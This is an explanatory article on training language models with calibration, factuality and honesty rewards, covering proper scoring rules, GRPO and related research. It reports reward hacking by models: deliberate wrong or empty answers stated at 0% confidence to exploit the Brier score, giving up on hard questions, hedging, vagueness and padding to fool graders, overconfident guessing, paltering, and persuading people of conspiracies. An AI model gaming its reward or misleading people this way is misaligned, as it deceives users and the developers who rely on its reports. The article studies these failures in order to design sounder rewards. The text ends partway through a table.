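# Training language models against calibration, factuality and honesty rewards

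## What the three rewards are meant to measure

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, and much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that score high more likely. In mathematics, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.

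Developers have tried to make language models more trustworthy by training them with rewards for three properties. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Factuality is how well its claims match the world, and honesty is how well its statements match what it believes or did. A training program cannot measure any of these directly from an answer, so each reward measures a proxy, and models have learned to score higher on the proxy without improving the property, which researchers call gaming or reward hacking.

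### From a reward to a changed model

The policy is the model being trained, which turns prompts into outputs. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It can be an exact-match check against an answer key, a fact-checking pipeline, a second language model acting as judge, a classifier or a person.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each one a reward r. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward m from r and divides by the group's standard deviation s to get the answer's advantage, A = (r − m) / s. It then updates the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule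 limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one answer's probability. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Only differences in reward within the group matter, so when all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from the question, even if all eight were wrong.

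Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which is a weight multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. With the penalty, shifting toward answers the reference model would rarely give helps only if the extra reward outweighs the added penalty. Some developers drop the penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics problems, omits it because the policy and the reference model together exceeded the memory of two graphics processors. Without the penalty, clipping still restrains each step, but nothing in the objective limits how far the policy moves from the reference model overall.

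### Three properties that come apart

Calibration can only be judged over many answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) borrows an illustration from the statistician A. P. Dawid: it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is calculated for each answer as the squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so 90% confidence in a wrong answer gives a penalty of 0.81.

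"Confidence" has two common meanings in this research. Stated confidence is a probability the model writes beside its answer. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which the user may not see. The two can differ, and studies vary in which they use.

For a short answer, factuality means whether the answer is correct. A long answer contains many claims, so two measures matter. Factual precision is the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports, and detail level is the number of supported claims.

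Honesty is harder to define because it depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the receiver to accept as true. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. For practical purposes, the benchmark defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The team asks three times, adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and records "no belief" if the answers conflict.

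*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty more broadly, as models' capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". Under that definition, an honest mistake counts as a failure of honesty, and scores will tend to rise as models learn more facts. Ren and colleagues have data against merging honesty with accuracy. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The narrower definition, which separates honesty from accuracy, seems more useful for training because a developer needs to know which of the two a reward has changed.

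An example shows how calibration, factuality and honesty differ. Suppose the fictional lighthouse at Cape Orrin opened in 1911 and stopped operating in 1998, and someone asks a model when it opened.

| Case | Model's belief | Answer | Factual? | Honest? | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 1907 | "1907", 90% confident | No | Yes | Intact, if nine in ten of its 90% answers are right |
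| True statement the model disbelieves | 1907 | "1911", 90% confident, to please a user who suggested it | Yes | No | Intact on the same condition, since only outcomes count |
| Calibrated model that knows little | None settled | "1890", 1% confident | No | Yes | Intact, if one in a hundred such guesses is right |
| True answer that misleads | Opened 1911, dark since 1998 | "1911", 99% confident, to a sailor who plans to steer by the light tonight, with no mention of 1998 | Yes | No false statement, but a deceptive omission | Intact, if 99 in 100 such answers are right |

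In an extreme version of the third row, a model is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this model has a calibration error of zero, even though it is useless.

The last row is an instance of paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes as technically true statements that mislead by leaving out key context. *JANUS* (2026) collects further methods from research on human communication, including selective emphasis, the order of arguments and the choice between equivalent descriptions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that was told to argue for conspiracy theories using only true claims. The model still raised belief in them, though this effect was much weaker than that of arguing against them, perhaps partly because of the model's lower compliance with the task (85.2%). A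 fact-checker that assesses each claim separately would find little wrong with such a text. Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions from their measure, so the lighthouse answer would pass it too.

### Why a reward for correctness teaches guessing

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for guessing and 0 for abstaining (declining to answer). Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries.

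Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never optimal under a right-or-wrong grader, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. Every such grader gives an abstention zero and accepts at least one other answer. Since the set of possible answers is finite, at least one non-abstaining answer has a positive chance of acceptance, and so a higher expected score than abstaining.

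Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how ranking models by accuracy can favor one that guesses more. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, but it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led with 21.8% correct to o4-mini's 20.2%. This suggests that o4-mini originally led because it guessed more often, not because it had greater knowledge.

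Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Such evaluations affect training because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with the scores in view. The effect is more direct in reinforcement learning, where the score is itself the training signal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) criticizes 1-or-0 rewards for treating a lucky guess like knowledge and an abstention like an error.

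Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question beyond the model's knowledge, and only correct answers earn a reward. Four are abstentions, three are wrong guesses and one is a guess that happens to be right. The lucky guess has an advantage of about 2.65, while the other seven answers have about −0.38 each, so the update discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong guess. This example shows the direction of the pressure on one question, but only experiments can show how far it spreads into a general habit of guessing. Developers can reverse the incentive by penalizing wrong answers, so that abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever confidence is low enough.

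### Overconfidence after correctness-only training

The cleanest comparison sets reinforcement learning with a correctness reward against supervised fine-tuning, in which the model simply learns to reproduce the right answers from labelled examples. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model both ways. They used 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and separately 500 from a content-moderation task. Confidence was the token probability of the final choice, and the reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty. On CommonsenseQA the results, in percent, were these:

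| Qwen3 size | Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Correctness-only reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| | Calibration error | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| 4 billion | Accuracy | 77.0 | 79.1 | 81.8 |
| | Calibration error | 21.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| 8 billion | Accuracy | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| | Calibration error | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

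Yaldiz and colleagues call the models trained with reinforcement learning extremely overconfident. Most of these models' answers did have a probability near 1, but the same was true before training. Calibration error fell modestly, largely because the models were right more often. The team's explanation is that the model settles on an answer during its written reasoning, and the final token repeats that choice with near-certainty whether or not the reasoning was sound. Reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the policy produces, and the policy produced no well-calibrated ones.

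The models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave their choice directly, while those trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first. This weakens the contrast between them, because they differ in reasoning as well as training method.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports a similar result from training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on identical data across seven tasks, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning, but only to 0.135 with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was also more accurate, 82.0% to 80.6%, so the trade-off in the table above does not always occur. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration to the training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning does best when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, while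 reinforcement learning keeps adding probability to any answer with even a slight advantage, until the model is nearly certain of it.

Both studies measured token probabilities. The evidence on stated confidence is similar, but the effect depended on the task. Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With a correctness reward alone, calibration error on that task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, with accuracy almost unchanged. The improvement on the training task came mostly from accuracy rising closer to the model's stated confidence, which had been too high all along.

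In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight reward schemes on three small models. The correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfidence, except in one run where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures. They also note that a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer does not depend on the stated confidence, so a model can write 99% every time, or 40%, without changing its reward. The reward therefore fails to correct overconfidence rather than encouraging it.

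The source of the overconfidence is less settled. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models trained only to predict the next word with the chat versions their developers built from them. The chat versions' average calibration error on a broad knowledge test was 15.8 percentage points higher. Chat training combines supervised fine-tuning on conversations with reinforcement learning from human preferences, so the result doesn't show that a correctness reward in particular causes the overconfidence. It does suggest that the calibrating effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on what the examples contain.

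A model's confidence can still carry useful information after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by how concentrated a model's token probabilities were, both before and after it reasoned through mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems the model then failed, but confidence over finished solutions helped identify the better ones. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of solutions reached 62.8% accuracy, against 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter hurt a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ranking answers well does not make a model calibrated, because it can give its better answers higher confidence and still be far too confident in all of them.

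### What a grader has to go on

An answer key can show whether "1911" is correct, but it can't fully measure calibration, factuality or honesty. For calibration, the grader has one stated confidence and one outcome, while the true probability shows only over many answers. Rewards built on the Brier score overcome this limitation on average. For factuality, the grader has the claims and whatever documents a search returned, and those documents may be incomplete or wrong. For honesty, it has the text but not the model's belief. Ren and colleagues try to recover beliefs through neutral questioning, but their automated pipeline agreed with hand labels on only 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

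An error rate of that size may be tolerable in a survey of finished models. Training is less forgiving. The policy writes many answers to every prompt, and whenever one scores well because the grader erred, the update makes that kind of answer more probable. Repeated over thousands of prompts, this amounts to a search for the grader's mistakes, without any need for the model to intend it. Five forms of gaming recur, and the lighthouse can illustrate each:

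- Hedging weakens a claim so that an error seems to cost less: "It may possibly have opened in 1907."
- Vagueness uses words with no settled meaning, which leaves the grader unsure what to check: "It opened quite some time ago."
- Verbosity surrounds the doubtful date with padding, such as several safe sentences about lighthouses in general.
- A confident tone adds assurance without adding evidence: "It opened in 1907, without question."
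- An unspecific claim is one that so many states of the world would make true that it tells the reader almost nothing: "It opened after 1800."

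## Writing a confidence reward that does not pay for wrong answers

A reward based only on correctness does not depend on the model's stated confidence. One remedy is to have the model write a confidence q, between 0 and 1, beside its answer, and to base the reward on both. The grader cannot observe the true probability that an answer is right, so the reward needs a formula whose average value is highest when q equals that probability. Statisticians call such a formula a proper scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

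"True probability" here means the model's chance of being right given what it knows. Any one answer is either right or wrong, but if seven in ten of the answers the model gives in the same state of knowledge are correct, the true probability is 0.7.

### Why the Brier score favors the true probability

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. Used as a reward it counts negatively, so the expected reward is

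−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right contains q. It is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the average reward is highest when q equals p. At p = 0.7, a confidence of either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 compared with a confidence of 70%.

Squaring the penalty matters because a model trained on the plain distance between confidence and outcome would learn to exaggerate. The expected value of that distance is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best confidence to state is 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

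The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the slope of its expected value is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. It differs from the Brier score mainly when confidence is near 0 or 1. A wrong answer scores −4.6 at 99% confidence and −6.9 at 99.9%, and the penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

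### Being wrong on purpose

The leftover term, −p(1 − p), does not contain q. It is harmless in weather forecasting because the forecaster cannot change the weather. But a language model writes the answer as well as the confidence, so it also controls p.

At p = 0.3 the best expected reward is −0.21, and at p = 0.9 it is −0.09. Suppose a model's uncertain best guess is that the Cape Orrin lighthouse opened in 1911, but it writes "the year 3000" with 0% confidence. Because that answer is certain to be wrong, the confidence is exactly right and the reward is 0, which is higher than the expected reward for any honest attempt short of certainty. If the model produces a few such answers by chance, training will make them more common.

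Damani and colleagues took a model that correctness training had already made accurate and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the old correctness reward back in. Writing 1[correct] for a number that is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

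1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])².

The correctness term adds p to the expected reward, making it p² − (q − p)². Stating the true probability (q = p) is still best and now gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward, and a deliberate error at 0% confidence still gets only 0.

The balance between the two terms is delicate. This table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with accurate confidence under four formulas. A deliberate error at 0% confidence has a reward of 0 under all four.

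| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | When trying beats a deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | Never |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | Whenever p is above 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | When p is above 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | When p is above about 0.65 |

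Doubling the Brier term to stress calibration makes giving up the better strategy whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues showed the problem with the log score in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also write −1, an invalid answer, with 0% confidence. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right. When the Brier score replaced the log score, the model kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

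### Conditions for a reward without the loophole

Tan and colleagues worked out which formulas are safe in general. They describe a reward by two functions, f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is then E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c). They call a scheme "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
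- For every p between 0 and 1, E(c, p) is highest at c = p and nowhere else, so the scheme is a proper scoring rule.
- The reward for accurate confidence, E(p, p), rises with p, so trying harder always pays.

A weaker version allows ties. The plain correctness reward meets it, because every stated confidence earns the same.

These conditions are easy to check. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c must be equal, and their common value h(c) must be negative for every c between 0 and 1. The slope of E(c, p) with respect to c is then (c − p)·h(c), which is positive below p and negative above it, so E peaks at c = p. The slope of E(p, p) with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest at p = 0, so it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

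At zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness plus the Brier score just meets this condition, since both answers earn 0. Doubling the Brier score violates it, since the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. With the log score, the right answer's reward falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no finite bonus for correctness can make up for it.

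A developer who prefers the log score can still use it by setting a minimum confidence above zero. Tan and colleagues had their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a confidence no lower than 1/202. They gave the log score a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which is small enough to close the loophole at every confidence the models could express.

They also prove that, apart from added constants, the rewards that meet the weak conditions are exactly the weighted sums of scores on quizzes that penalize wrong answers. In each quiz, which follows a design described by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The model's answer is entered in every quiz whose threshold t is below its stated confidence, and the weights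 can be any non-negative values. Correctness plus the Brier score corresponds to a weight of 2(1 − t), so quizzes with low thresholds count most. A model that overstates its confidence is entered in quizzes it should have skipped, while understating it means missing some that were worth taking.

### Whether models find the loophole

These results describe the best strategy, which training may not reach. Tan and colleagues tested whether it does on three small models: Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Their most revealing dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They kept both useful paragraphs for the easy questions, removed one for the medium questions and removed both for the hard ones, so the model had to rely on memory. They also used two sets of mathematics problems,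 BigMath and DeepMath-103K.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 after training, in percent.

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | BigMath hard | DeepMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
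| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

As the 50% threshold predicts, the double Brier reward did more damage on harder questions. Compared with correctness-only training, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. A developer who watches only overall accuracy can easily miss this kind of damage, because overall accuracy may rise as the model improves on easy questions and gives up on hard ones.

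Transcripts from the last training step show how the model declined to answer. On one question, six of its eight answers were phrases such as "Unknown" or "No information" with a confidence of 0, and the other two were real attempts with confidences of 60 and 70. On a question that was easier for the model, all eight were real attempts, with confidences of 60 or 70.

The other two models behaved similarly. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3 declined to answer 53% of the time after training with double Brier, 25% with single Brier and 6% with correctness only. Gemma declined 67%, 3% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. However, the full-strength log score did not harm Gemma, despite the incentive to give up.

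Qwen3 declined to answer 25% of the time under single Brier, a supposedly safe reward. It declined about as often before training (27%), so single Brier did not teach it to give up, but did little to stop it either. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, the correctness reward averages 0.05, while correctness plus Brier averages 0.05², or 0.0025. The average reward for trying is still positive, but it may be too small to have much effect in training. Accuracy was modestly lower, at 18.9% against 21.3%.

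Double Brier did no harm on BigMath, although many BigMath problems were well within the range where giving up earns a higher reward. Tan and colleagues don't explain why. The model may be more likely to answer "unknown" when a paragraph is missing than at the end of a calculation, so training had fewer such answers to strengthen. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same model and reward ended at zero accuracy on DeepMath, also a mathematics dataset. An incentive to give up makes the failure possible, but nobody can yet predict from the reward formula and the dataset whether it will happen.

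### What RLCR achieved

For RLCR, Damani and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the same 20,000 incomplete HotpotQA questions as in their correctness-only run. The model reasoned and answered, then analyzed in writing what might be wrong with its answer, and finally stated a confidence. An extra reward for following this format had the same weight as the calibration reward. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

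| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model supplying the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether answers were right, while running one model instead of two. After RLCR, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after training on correctness alone.

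The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis. Telling the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics had a similar effect. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. Results varied more across other models. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

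One RLCR variant made errors that looked deliberate. Before the mathematics training, the team briefly trained a model to write better analyses, using 500 examples. Calibration improved, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. The model would often reach the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Damani and colleagues attribute this to a habit from training on numerical answers. Their explanation seems right, since adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

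The weakest result is the calibration error of 0.21 on new tasks. This is less than half the correctness-trained model's error, but stated confidence still differs from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model's confidences also contradict one another across replies to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on new tasks. For example, a model might give 1907 a 60% chance in one reply and 1911 a 70% chance in the next. Correctness-only training produced larger excesses. The RLCR reward scores each reply separately, so it does not directly penalize these contradictions.

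RLCR's success also leaves open how much the log score matters in practice. In a run with correctness plus the full log score, the model did not collapse, and it reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA with a calibration error of 0.07. This seems to conflict with the results for the smaller Qwen2.5. Model size and the choice of test may both be part of the reason. These HotpotQA test questions kept both useful paragraphs, so a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing would lose little accuracy on them.

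### Fixing the answer first

The loophole exists because the model controls both the answer and the confidence, so another solution is to reward only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The model first answers a trivia question. That answer becomes part of a fixed prompt, and in a separate step the model rates its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 10. Training adjusts the model only for this rating.

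The reward is the log score alone. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the team shifts confidences of 0 and 10 inward by a small constant. They rescale the result to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 for a reply in the wrong format. Because the answer is already fixed, the model cannot change p, the probability that the answer is correct, so a proper scoring rule needs no bonus for correctness. Calibration improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

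The drawback is that the model does not learn to answer better. A developer who wants both has to train for accuracy first and for confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues tried that sequence, using the Brier score in the second stage and adjusting only the analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on new tasks, somewhat worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. They suggest that after correctness training, the model's outputs may vary too little for it to learn from them. The evidence is a single comparison by the developers of RLCR, who tested their own adaptation of the idea.

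### Rewards that lean toward doubt or confidence

Many formulas meet Tan and colleagues' conditions, but they differ in how they penalize misstated confidence. Correctness plus Brier penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. The Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, penalizes overstatement more. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A model that is unsure of its chances therefore does better under this reward by erring on the low side. Tan and colleagues also constructed a family of rewards that penalize understatement more. Under one of them, stating 90% lowers the average reward by about 0.018 and stating 50% lowers it by about 0.024.

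The same strategy maximizes all of these rewards, so in theory how heavily each one punishes overstatement should make no difference to a perfectly trained model. In the experiments, however, models trained with rewards that punish overstatement less ended up more overconfident. The order mostly matched the theory across datasets and models. The exception was Qwen3 on DeepMath, because of its badly formatted answers.

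Accuracy tended to fall as the rewards punished overconfidence more heavily. The effect was negligible on BigMath but large on DeepMath, where Qwen2.5 scored 33% on easy problems with the hybrid reward and 51% with correctness plus Brier. Tan and colleagues suggest that because the model is still overconfident early in training, a heavy penalty on overconfidence favors low-confidence replies. These are less often right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from. A reward can therefore slow learning even if it doesn't have the loophole.

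A model can also get stuck misreporting its confidence during training. In some runs on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's average confidence stayed near 10% for hundreds of steps while its accuracy kept improving. Its written analyses sounded sure of the answer, so it had probably misread the 0 to 100 scale as 0 to 10. Under the Brier score, 10% does better than 95% whenever the chance of being right is below about 52%. The model's chance was lower than that on most of these questions, so the misreading could have raised its reward early on. The Brier score can't fully explain the problem, though, because it also appeared in a run with the correctness-only reward, which doesn't depend on confidence. Most reruns did not show the problem.

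### How the optimizer can spoil a proper reward

Even a sound reward formula can produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm alters the rewards before using them. GRPO does this when it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed the effect on questions with chance outcomes, where the model states the probability of an event and the log score is the only reward.

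Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half of a group's replies state 70% while the other half state 80%. The replies that state 80% score 0.13 more than the others if the event happens and 0.41 less if it doesn't. On average, they score about 0.03 less, as they should under a proper scoring rule.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the sizes of these differences. Whichever half did better gets an advantage of +1, and the other half gets −1. The 80% replies receive +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, so the update favors them. Once the model's stated confidence reaches 80%, the same arithmetic favors 90%. After normalization, the update favors whichever confidence level scores better more often, regardless of the size of the penalty when it scores worse.

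Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions from 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO pushed the stated probability to 1% for nearly every category whose true probability was below one half, and to 99% for those above it. They then trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on data from a laboratory experiment, using questions about whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell.

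| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reply with the average of the others in its group, and PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation, and both gave well-calibrated models. Clipping, the rule that limits each update, made no difference. Accuracy was almost the same throughout because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore not have noticed the problem.

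These experiments involved events with a single outcome for the whole group. When a model answers factual questions, some replies in a group are right and others wrong, so the distortion may take a different form. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both trained without the division, so their results don't show how much harm it would have done there. Leaving it out has little downside and seems safer.

Forecasting raises a further difficulty because each event happens only once and its outcome is a noisy guide to its probability. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning an American football game in progress. Training failed when they based the reward on which team won. They attribute this to the noise in single outcomes, and also found that the updates corrupted the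 model's written reasoning.

They replaced the outcome with the win rate w in past games that had reached a similar situation. If w is accurate, the same forecast q minimizes both the penalty (q − w)² and the expected Brier score, but the penalty is much less noisy. They also kept the updates from acting on the reasoning, either by having the model forecast directly or by excluding the reasoning from the calculation. When the model forecast directly, it matched the betting market's calibration.

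Bereket and Leskovec, by contrast, obtained good calibration from single outcomes after removing the division, so noise does not always prevent it. A win rate can also be calculated only where similar situations recur often enough, which rules out most questions about elections, wars or new technologies. Even where a win rate can be calculated, a model may add little to it. In the football experiment, a simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the trained model.

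## Rewarding doubt in words: abstentions and hedges

A stated confidence of 60% leaves the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. A model can also express doubt in words, by abstaining or by answering with a hedge such as "possibly". A grader can easily recognize an abstention and give it a fixed score. Hedges are harder to score because each one qualifies a claim that may be right or wrong.

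### A price for wrong answers

The usual rule for abstention is the one from Kalai and colleagues' quizzes: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the user requires. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 50% sure expects 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. Some developers choose the penalty λ directly, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 10 to about 91%.

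Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models, all leading at the time, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that is right nine times in ten averages about −9 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

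*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions accompanied by retrieved web pages. The main reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper also tested other values for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

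| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
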